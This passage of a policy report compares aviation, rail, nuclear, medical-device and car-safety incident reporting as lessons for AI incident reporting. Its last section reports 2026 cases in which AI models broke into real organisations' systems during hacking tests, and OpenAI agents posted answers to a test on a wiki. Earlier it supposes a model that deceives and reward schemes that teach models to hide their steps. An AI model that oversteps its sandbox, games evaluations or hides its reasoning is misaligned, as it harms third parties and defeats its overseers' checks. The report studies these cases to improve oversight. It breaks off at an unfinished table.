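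This volume of reports shows that people trust the system, but it does not measure how much safer the system has made flying. NASA credits the system with a large part in several reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA also concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. The reports are voluntary, and NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify them, so a rise in reports about a hazard may only mean that more people are reporting it.

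An account of the Los Angeles incident is nearly as useful to other pilots without the reporter's name, the airline or the date, because the cause was a faded marking.

### Evidence that protection brings in more reports

The ASRS has always protected its reporters, so its growth cannot show the effect of protection. Denmark is a better test because its aviation authority lost and then regained the power to keep reports private.

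In 1997, the country's freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

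Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. Officials who disclose a report now commit an offence. People who report within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over what they report, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. But the same law also made reporting compulsory and introduced a penalty for failing to report.

GAIN Working Group E, an international group that wrote a guide to reporting without blame, gives the counts for air traffic control. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the change for flight crews.

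| Reports | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to the authority, 1996 to 1998 | 1996 level | Half that level | The authority had to disclose reports |
| All air traffic control reports | 15 a year | 980 in the first year | Protection, compulsory reporting and more types of reportable event |
| Aircraft that came too close together | 15 a year | 40–50 in the first year | Protection and compulsory reporting |
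| Flight crews' reports | Earlier level | More than 75% higher | Protection and compulsory reporting |

The 65-fold rise in air traffic control reports exaggerates the effect of protection. The new rules covered many minor events, and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes reports that range from small deviations and technical malfunctions to serious losses of separation. Losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison because controllers had reported them before the law changed. The number of these reports roughly tripled.

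Even that increase could be partly due to the new duty to report, or to investigators' campaign to brief controllers on the system. The fall after 1997 is clearer evidence, because Denmark had not changed the duty to report. It is still only one country's experience over a few years.

These figures provide a rough check on the earlier invented example, in which hiding developers' names multiplied the number of reports by 2.5. If disclosure halves reporting, confidentiality doubles it, so a de-identified system can lose half of what others learn from each report and they will still learn as much in total as from a public one. It can lose 43% if confidentiality increases reporting by 75%, and 67% if it triples reporting. The 2.5 was therefore a reasonable guess for Danish aviation, though most of those reports came from individuals rather than companies.

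Protecting people who report incidents may also improve what they write. In *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, Dekker and Laursen (2007) cite earlier research that found confidential reports were typically more candid. They add that reporting has fallen sharply, or stopped, where court proceedings threatened to expose contributors. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits. This is weaker evidence, because people do not always do what they say they would.

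The Danish increase lasted, with the authority receiving about 3,700 reports a year over the first five years. After analysts noticed many reports of aircraft straying onto runways, the authority began a campaign in autumn 2002 and traced much of the problem to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported cases among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Total reporting stayed high, so the fall probably did not happen because pilots lost interest in reporting.

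Denmark also shows that an agency can keep a reporter's name secret and still publish too little. Until 2003, the Danish authority's anonymised yearly report contained mainly statistics. In 2004, the authority added analysis and its own responses. California's Office of Emergency Services will have to publish only an anonymised report of mainly statistics, like Denmark's earlier ones.

### Close calls on American railroads

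The Federal Railroad Administration based its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on the ASRS. A railroad worker reports a near miss to an outside body, now NASA, which interviews the worker and removes identifying details. The account then goes to a team at the worker's railroad, made up of union representatives, managers and a government inspector. The team looks for causes and advises senior managers on what to change. Reporting protects the worker from discipline and the railroad from government penalties for the event.

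Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed the first four sites for about five years each. The sites were at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, though the results identify them only by number. The Federal Railroad Administration funded the evaluation, and one of its staff co-wrote it.

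| Site | Outcome | Without C3RS | With C3RS | Change | Change at comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-factors derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison site |
| 2 | Injuries per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | No comparison site |
| 3 | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | No comparison site |
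| 4 | Human-factors derailments per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% (not significant) | −39% |

Sites 1 and 4 had the same percentage fall, but only Site 1's counts in favour of C3RS, because derailments at Site 4 fell about as much as elsewhere on the same railroad, where workers did not have the system.

Site 1 is the best evidence that C3RS prevents accidents. Its starting rate was more than twice that of its comparison site, so it may have had easier improvements left to make, and a site that starts with an unusually bad record tends to improve anyway. The evaluation covered three and a half years before the changes began, which makes it less likely that the high starting rate was just bad luck.

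The results for Site 2 are less reliable, because the evaluators compared periods of high and low use of C3RS, which they defined after talking to people there. But the improvement has a convincing explanation. When a train ran through a switch set the wrong way, the crew sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves to avoid punishment. If they repaired it badly, the next train could derail. Once crews were protected from punishment, they told a manager, who had the switch fixed immediately, so a report could prevent an accident before anyone had analysed it.

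Site 4 had over three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site but the worst results, so more reports did not mean more safety. Ranney and colleagues found that some workers there mainly wanted immunity and gave few useful details. The railroad also disciplined one worker for an offense related to a report, and he lost six months of work. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83% at Sites 1 and 2.

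*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), a later evaluation covering more railroads, found that many reports still lacked detail and took a long time to process. Confidentiality was also weaker at small railroads. Only 15.5% of the corrective actions were engineering changes, while 43.5% were administrative or organisational.

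Few American railroads participate in C3RS. Wei and Heim put the number at 23 of about 800, and both freight railroads in the original trial withdrew. However, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a new trial at a railroad in the largest size class.

For B, the main limitation is that a C3RS report goes back to the railroad it came from. In the terms of the accident studies, Ranney and colleagues measured direct learning (β), although through a confidential intermediary. Other railroads receive trends and some examples of remedies, such as those in the Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Corrective Actions / Risk Mitigation Interventions* (2024). The evaluation did not measure whether these made other railroads safer.

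Britain's equivalent, CIRAS, began in Scotland in 1996 and became national after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, which killed 31 people. CIRAS staff interview a worker, send the employer an account without the worker's name, and pass the employer's reply back to the worker. In the national expansion, main-line companies joined at the same time, and the collision had also prompted other safety reforms, so it would be hard to find a comparison group as good as Site 1's. CIRAS therefore adds little to the evidence on accidents.

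### Nuclear companies that read one another's reports

The closest parallel to AI developers sharing incident reports comes from American nuclear power, where companies do the reporting. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The manufacturer and the federal regulator knew about the event, but the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there too, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

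Later that year, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. Plants send INPO accounts of what went wrong. Its staff pick out the events that matter to other plants and send members an analysis with recommendations. The public cannot read these reports.

INPO also checks whether members act on what they read. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. A company that ignores a warning may therefore face embarrassment among its peers and higher premiums, whereas the ASRS cannot impose either on an airport.

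Nuclear power's arrangement is almost the reverse of California's. INPO writes its reports mainly for other operators, and has given the regulator copies on condition that they stay private. A campaign group sued for access to some of these reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them.

American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980, but INPO's share of the credit is unclear. Every company that ran a reactor joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare. The regulator also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and companies improved their control rooms and trained operators on better simulators. Peer pressure could also be slow. INPO had already criticised how the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was run before the regulator shut it down in 1987, after learning that control-room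 operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO is strong evidence that companies will share detailed accounts of their own failures for decades if outsiders cannot read them, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents this sharing prevents.

### Design lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, workplace safety and healthcare to find features that AI incident reporting could copy. They chose industries with well-developed reporting, so the review cannot show that a particular feature made a system succeed. An industry whose reporting system collapsed would be less likely to appear, which is the problem of missing failures that Denrell described. C3RS is a useful exception because it has the same design and operator as the ASRS but has been less successful.

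Wei and Heim's most relevant finding for the AI laws is that a single reporting system rarely succeeds both in helping an industry learn and in holding companies responsible. A company that expects a fine will report as little as it can. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes, and they find that agencies without enforcement powers usually run the ones meant for learning. California's Office of Emergency Services is a little like NASA in that it cannot fine a developer itself. But under SB 53 the state can seek fines from a large developer for failing to report or for breaking its own safety framework, and the act gives the developer nothing like a pilot's immunity for what a report reveals.

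Reports that only officials use can still improve safety by giving companies a reason to be more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to a state's attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The expression "lessons learned" leaves out this benefit of government-only reporting, although such reporting still does not tell B what to look for.

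Wei and Heim also recommend voluntary channels alongside compulsory ones, because compulsory reporting usually covers only severe harm. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An AI law that requires reports only after deaths or a large rise in catastrophic risk would leave most less severe incidents to a voluntary channel, and companies or their employees would need a reason to use it.

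Different kinds of reporter can also catch incidents that others miss. The FAA has a database of wildlife collisions with aircraft, and one study estimated that it includes 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. At least ten other sources supplement the main reporting system. For AI, engineers, outside testers and customers might each see part of an incident that the developer never reports.

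### How far the comparison holds for AI

An airline pilot who reports an incident could fear losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear by waiving the penalty. An AI developer is more likely to worry about lawsuits, lost customers and rivals learning its methods. A waiver of fines would do little to address these concerns.

Confidentiality would do more to encourage candid reporting, and some evidence suggests that organisations respond to it. Danish operators objected when their reports became public, and even the country's accident investigators started to withhold information. Nuclear companies share incident reports with competitors on condition that the public does not see them. Companies may still be less candid than pilots, since lawyers often review what they write. Wei and Heim warn that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave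 less information in their reports to an AI equivalent of INPO, even if those reports stayed secret.

The AI industry could also have a reporting channel for individuals. The engineer who found the deception at A might report it even if A's managers preferred not to, and California's portal already accepts confidential reports from the public. But perhaps five people at A know about the incident, so A could probably guess who reported it from the technical details alone. Small railroads have the same problem. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes depend on unions to defend the people who report, and Wei and Heim point out that AI companies have almost no unions.

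The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem. An airline pilot who filed a report in February 2026 was one of thousands, while A may be one of fewer than ten companies that could have had the incident. The C3RS evaluation shows that replacing names with numbers does little to conceal identities in a small group. It states that Site 4 withdrew and that the only two sites to withdraw were the freight railroads, so a reader can work out that Site 4 was either Union Pacific or Canadian Pacific.

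INPO avoids this difficulty because it does not need to hide a plant's identity from other members. It keeps the reports from outsiders and gives all members a reason to use what they learn responsibly. A group of ten developers could do the same. However, when INPO began, most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so a plant in Ohio could not take customers from one in Pennsylvania. Developers A and B sell similar products to the same people. Wei and Heim expect this competition to make voluntary sharing harder, and note that developers have been reluctant to disclose technical details about their models and training data.

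INPO survived when some of those electricity companies later had to compete in wholesale markets. By then they had been sharing reports for nearly 20 years, and they had learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could damage the whole industry. AI developers might cooperate for the same reason, but perhaps only after an accident in their own industry.

Aviation also has the advantage that other people can see the aircraft, so someone else may report a pilot's mistake. Immunity is worth roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. To use invented numbers, if a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 and there is a 5% chance that somebody else reports the mistake, immunity is worth $1,000, which easily justifies half an hour of paperwork. If the chance is 0.1%, it is worth $20. In Denmark's system, a pilot's report cannot incriminate a controller who has reported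 the same event, so each has a reason to report in case the other does.

Nobody outside A can see its training runs, so A could retrain its model and say nothing, and an offer of immunity would give it little reason to report. The railroad crews who secretly repaired switches are the best counterexample, because protection persuaded them to report damage that their managers might never have traced to them. But those crews knew that another train was coming, and a manager could fix the switch the same day. A would get no such immediate benefit from reporting a model it had already retrained. To make immunity attractive, a government would probably have to create a real chance that A would be found out, for example by inspecting its logs or protecting employees who report.

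## Cases in which a government agency held the reports and others could not see them

NASA's reporting system and the nuclear industry's INPO keep reporters' identities or reports private, but their job is to share the lessons. California's Office of Emergency Services will hold developer A's report, but sharing lessons is not its job. Three American agencies have been in roughly the same position: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with medical devices, NASA with a survey of pilots, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) with cars.

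A lesson can fail to get from such an agency to B in three ways. The people who need the reports may be unable to see them. The agency may never work out what the reports mean. Or it may understand the danger and fail to warn the people exposed to it. B would be equally ignorant in each case, but the remedies differ. More analysts, for example, would not help B if the agency kept their findings to itself.

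### Surgical staplers and the FDA's second database

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it with staples. If it cuts a major blood vessel and fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device failures, and "there was nothing", he told Kaiser Health News for its March 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

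Kwazneski, Six and Stahlfeld then sent a survey to the directors of 124 training programmes in minimally invasive surgery, and 44 replied. Of those, 86% had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had, and a quarter said a malfunction had forced them to change an operation significantly. Surgeons who had had trouble were probably more likely to reply, but even if none of the other 80 directors had seen or heard of a malfunction, the 86% would fall only to about 31% of all 124.

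The FDA had thousands of reports about these failures. In the 1990s it was receiving thousands of device reports a month, and about 15 people had to read them. Many were so alike that Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, called the work "mind-numbing". The agency therefore created *alternative summary reporting*. A manufacturer could apply for an exemption for known problems with a particular device, then send the FDA a spreadsheet every few months instead of filing each incident in MAUDE. Reviewers could scan the spreadsheets for new problems or sudden increases.

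In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren said the programme began in 1997 and that the FDA had granted 108 exemptions. Kessler said it began in 2000 and that the FDA published the list of exempt devices at the time. The FDA later stopped publishing the list.

Spreadsheets were a reasonable way to save staff time, and the FDA could have posted them online. Instead, nearly 10,000 stapler malfunction reports went into an internal database in 2016, while companies filed 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in MAUDE, the public database. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for staplers that year would have found fewer than 1% of the reports.

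Hardly anyone outside knew that the rest existed. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Kaiser Health News that he had "never heard anything about it". Neither had the leading device experts at ECRI, a non-profit that publishes a yearly list of hazards in medical technology, nor a biomedical engineer who regularly scanned the public reports for several hospital groups. These were the people most likely to have spotted a pattern. Anyone who did find out could file a freedom of information request, which might take two years. B is slightly better off because it knows that California has an office that receives reports.

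The near-empty public record also misled people. S. Lori Brown, a former FDA official, said that doctors who relied on it could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a device's safety. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, said sales representatives could print out only the public reports and use them to win over a doctor. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used the exemption, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it did not. A surgeon comparing their public records would therefore have seen all the failures Ethicon reported but only some of Medtronic's. Denrell's argument about hidden failures applies here too, and in this case hiding them could also increase sales.

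### What the FDA knew and whom it told

The public record on stapling was larger than Kwazneski's search suggested. FDA analysts counted more than 41,000 individual reports about staplers and staples from January 2011 to March 2018, including 366 deaths. Companies filed so few reports under "staplers" that they must have filed most of these under "staples", which experts described as another name for the same problem. The confusing labels made many of the public reports hard to find. According to Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, the total for 2011 to 2018 came to nearly 110,000 once the FDA added 56,000 non-public reports, so about half had been hidden.

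The agency had also noticed the problem early. In a 2004 article in a surgical journal, Brown, then at the FDA, found that stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 reports in the first 28 months of summary reporting. She called the 112 deaths in public reports from 1994 to 2001 a "reason for concern". The FDA says it issued other communications about staplers before 2019. By 2013, the warnings evidently had not reached many surgeons or changed the rules. Kwazneski was still describing the malfunctions as "unacknowledged" that year, and the FDA still regulated staplers in its lowest-risk class, with tongue depressors and bandages.

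An FDA official defended the programme by saying it was for problems that were "well-known and well-documented with the FDA". But many surgeons did not know about them. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. After five reports of reward schemes that teach models to hide their steps, its staff might file the sixth as routine, even though another developer had heard of none of them.

The FDA wrote to health care providers about staplers on 8 March 2019, the day after the investigation came out, as RAPS reported. In May an advisory panel voted unanimously to put staplers in a higher-risk class. In June the FDA withdrew the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and posted the data back to 1999. The FDA completed the change of class in October 2021. Under FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), manufacturers of staplers for internal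 use need the agency's review before selling a new one, and labels must advise against using staplers on the aorta.

Publicity probably sped this up, though the FDA had withdrawn the staplers' exemption in February, before the story appeared. By then, reporters had been asking about the programme for months.

*Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database* (Lupkin, 2019) counted 5.7 million incidents in the released files, including 2.4 million for blood glucose meters and 2.1 million for dental implants. The files also included 176 deaths, although companies were supposed to report deaths this way only for certain heart valves. Of the 59 death reports that broke this rule, only eight appeared to have led to a corrected entry. The FDA said it normally contacted the manufacturer in such cases and sometimes also required a public report, but the small number of corrections suggests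 that nobody was checking the spreadsheets very closely.

The release left out the codes that recorded what happened to patients, so Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager, could not tell whether any of the nearly half a million breast implant reports involved cancer. The reports also do not give the number of operations, which anyone would need to work out how often staplers fail. Surgeons could still use the reports, because a surgeon who knows that staplers quite often fail to fire can prepare to stop the bleeding by hand without knowing the cause. B builds its own models, so it is more like a rival stapler maker and would need to know why the device failed.

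Manufacturers can still report malfunctions in more than 5,600 types of device as quarterly summaries, but these now appear publicly in MAUDE. Patient advocates told Lupkin that the incidents in these summaries would be hard to tally, because a summary of 156 incidents looks like a single report with a note attached. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, one public report about pelvic mesh covered as many as 1,175 patients. California's yearly summary could mislead B in the same way if it counted reports without giving the number of incidents in each.

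### NASA's survey of pilots

Reports to the ASRS are voluntary, so NASA cannot use them to measure how often something goes wrong. To find out, NASA paid a contractor, Battelle, to telephone a sample of pilots and ask how many bird strikes, near collisions and other events they had recently experienced. This survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), included about 25,000 interviews with airline pilots and 5,000 with other pilots between April 2001 and December 2004, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008). The project cost about $11 million.

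The survey's early results implied that about 909 flights a year landed without clearance from the control tower, while the ASRS had recorded 530 in the previous year. The FAA saw the high rates as a reason to distrust the survey. In this example the objection was weak, because a voluntary reporting system like the ASRS will always miss some events.

In August 2003, officials from the two agencies agreed not to release any results until working groups from government and the aviation industry had reviewed them. The groups met twice, never saw the raw data and disbanded without agreeing on whether the results were valid. NASA still kept to the agreement, so the results stayed private by default, although nobody was reviewing them any longer.

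NASA refused the Associated Press's request for the pilot survey data, writing that release could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines whose pilots had taken part. *Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety* (Beamish, 2007) made the refusal public in October 2007, and Congress held a hearing nine days later. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, testified that the legal ground for refusing was a duty to protect confidential commercial information that people had volunteered (*Statement of Michael D. Griffin*, 2007). He regretted any impression that NASA had put commercial interests ahead of safety, and promised to release what it could.

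NASA had a better reason for caution, which it did not stress in its letter. Unlike pilots who file with the ASRS, the pilots surveyed had no protection from FAA penalties, and a reader might have identified some of them.

NASA published the data on 31 December 2007, with heavy redactions and no analysis. The document ran to more than 16,000 pages, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Committee Asks GAO to Analyze NASA's Air Safety Survey Data* (2008). National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes what the redactions did to it:

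- NASA separated most pilots' answers from the number of flights they had made, so analysts could not calculate how often an event happened per flight.
- A second release, in September 2008, restored the number of flights but put each type of event in a separate file. Analysts could no longer check whether a pilot who reported an absurd number of bird strikes had given absurd answers elsewhere.
- Both releases gave only the year of each interview. Nobody could use them to see whether bird strikes rose in summer, or whether a new procedure had worked within a few months.

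The Council's committee blamed poor planning. The survey team had promised pilots confidentiality and had not expected NASA to have to release their answers to the public, so NASA had to devise a redaction method in a hurry. NASA could have avoided some of the damage, for instance by publishing total flights for more groups of pilots, which would not have exposed anyone.

It is hard to say that pilots or airlines missed much from the survey. FlightGlobal reported that sources had told the Associated Press the survey found twice as many bird strikes, runway incursions and near misses as other systems. But the National Research Council found that many of the answers were implausibly large, that pilots often rounded their numbers, and that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft. It recommended against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. GAO's *Aviation Safety*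 (2009), a review by Congress's auditors, was more favorable, calling the project "a successful proof of concept" whose flaws a new survey could fix. The two assessments are compatible because GAO was mainly judging the survey's design, while the Council was also judging the answers.

Secrecy may have harmed the survey more than it harmed aviation. If outside statisticians had seen the answers in 2002, they could have pointed out the implausible ones while Battelle still had two years of interviews to do. GAO noted that other agencies have ways to give suitable researchers access to sensitive data, which would also have protected the pilots. Even a perfect survey would have shown airlines only how common each event was, because its questions did not cover causes.

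### The General Motors ignition switch

In some General Motors (GM) cars, a knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and prevented the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

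NHTSA had been receiving evidence of the fault since 2003. Under a law passed in 2000, carmakers send it early-warning data every quarter, including counts of complaints and warranty claims, field reports about particular faults, and every claim of death or injury. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that GM had filed about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled. Many of these must have concerned other faults, but some described the switch fault exactly.

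In a March 2005 report, a GM employee wrote that a Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder. GM filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a similar report from 2007 under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about the key turning by accident under "Steering". NHTSA gave carmakers 24 codes to cover vehicles with more than 15,000 parts, and its analysts declined to advise them on which to use. Counting reports by code would have split this one fault across several categories.

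In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper reported on a fatal crash in which a Cobalt's air bags had not inflated. The trooper had searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints of Cobalt ignitions switching off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned to "accessory" and disabled the air bags. GM sent NHTSA the report that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither noted the connection between the ignition and the air bags.

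The trooper had some advantages over NHTSA's staff, including a particular crash to explain. The staff had far more material and much less time for each item. In 2014 one person did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day in roughly half his working hours, which allows about 45 seconds for each. Three of the people assigned to air bags had no training in them. The statistical tests had no baseline for normal results, so staff could not tell a real defect from chance. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records. One manufacturer left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its reports, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission.

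In November 2007 NHTSA considered investigating air bags in two GM cars, the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. It decided against an investigation and did not record why. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over. A follow-up by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out.

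The complaints that the trooper used were public, so secrecy was not the main problem. The case shows how little an agency can learn from a large number of reports if it lacks the staff to understand them. It also supports giving more people access, because an outsider who asked a good question about five complaints found what the agency had missed. GM may share more of the blame than these findings suggest, because the auditors did not examine whether the company had told NHTSA everything it knew.

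### Warnings that do not need a company's name

The FDA's eventual warning about staplers is a more encouraging example. Its analysts combined reports from many hospitals and companies and described the pattern by type of device. The most common problems included staple lines that came open. The agency advised surgeons not to use staplers on large blood vessels, and surgeons could follow that advice without knowing which company's stapler had failed. Naming one company might have misled them, because the surgeons in Kwazneski and colleagues' survey reported malfunctions with both Covidien's staplers (36%) and Ethicon's (30%).

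The FDA could have sent this advice years earlier without giving up anyone's confidentiality. NASA's ASRS alerts and Denmark's campaign against runway incursions spread lessons in much the same way, without a newspaper investigation to prompt them. The organisations behind them treated spreading lessons as part of their work.

| What went wrong | Clearest example | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
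| Others could not see the reports | Stapler malfunctions outside MAUDE | Publication, or access for approved readers |
| The agency did not work out what the reports meant | The GM ignition switch | Trained staff, consistent descriptions of causes, inspection of companies' records |
| The agency saw a danger but its warnings did not get through | Staplers after Brown's 2004 article | A duty to warn users directly, or to explain a decision not to |

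An agency can fail in more than one of these ways at once, as the FDA did. Wider access gives some protection against all three, because outside readers can notice what the agency's staff miss and issue warnings themselves. That protection is incomplete, since the ignition complaints sat on a public website for years.

### How many accidents earlier release would have prevented

Nobody knows how many of these deaths earlier release would have prevented. For the ignition switch, the answer depends mainly on what NHTSA would have found if it had investigated in 2007. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of the deaths came after NHTSA decided not to investigate, and that a recall would have fixed 70% of the cars in time. An investigation with a 50% chance of leading to a recall would have saved about 28 lives on average, and one with a 10% chance would have saved about six. The estimate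 for staplers would be even rougher, because many surgeons already knew from experience that the devices could fail, and some deaths may have had more to do with how surgeons used them.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they became known through journalists or a large number of deaths. When an agency reads confidential reports and gets a fault fixed, there is no scandal, so a collection of scandals makes government-only reporting look worse than it is. But some agencies may have missed lessons without anyone having noticed yet.

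Comparing the number of reports before and after a release is also inconclusive. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving its staples to the public database in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Most of the increase probably came from failures that the company would previously have reported to the FDA in a spreadsheet, since the staples had almost certainly not become 11 times as dangerous.

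## How AI developers learned of one another's failures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, four leading AI developers found that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skill. The models were supposed to attack made-up targets with no connection to the internet. Some of the break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed at least one. The dates in their statements show how each company heard about the others' failures and whether government agencies helped.

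### How the news spread

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) had broken into its systems. The company had stopped the attack, apparently without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

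Anthropic then checked whether the same thing had happened with its own models. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the access.

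All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither knew that the tests had internet access. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

Irregular also tested models for other developers. Its spokesperson said that "relevant labs were notified in late July" (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

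The other companies' incidents at Irregular became public more slowly. Willison, a programmer who tracks these cases, quotes an OpenAI post from early August in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026). The post describes a model that attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, after the news site The Information found out about it. A Meta spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

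Google waited the longest to disclose an incident. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Google learned of this at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google contacted the companies but made no public statement until 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. It told the Journal that the hacks did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was real.

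### Incidents found by outsiders and by a wider search

Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, spent part of August searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a little-used German wiki. The agents, which belonged to OpenAI, had used the wiki as a message board to share answers to a test.

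Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to Satter, another Reuters journalist. A spokesperson said the wiki did not belong in the company's report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated.

Publication started a wider search. Volunteers began finding more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and by 9 September Reuters had reported at least ten. Later that month, Von Arx and two colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May. RubyGems is a service that distributes software. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had searched its own sites for similar activity and found some.

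Anthropic had missed an incident too. In August, while collecting test records for the research organisation METR to review, it found a set that its first search had left out. The set included a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

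The January incident may have been the most valuable one to catch early. It happened in a test by the same firm and had the same basic cause as the later ones, an internet connection that should not have been there. If Anthropic had noticed it and told Irregular in February, that might have prevented Google's three incidents in May and Anthropic's own later ones. No reporting law would have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes a similar point about European law, under which every reporting duty begins only when the company knows of an incident. It adds that almost no other developer could afford a search as large as Anthropic's.

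### What needed publicity and what needed only a warning

The table gives a judgement on whether each discovery would have happened if the news had travelled privately.

| Step | What prompted it | Would a private warning have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
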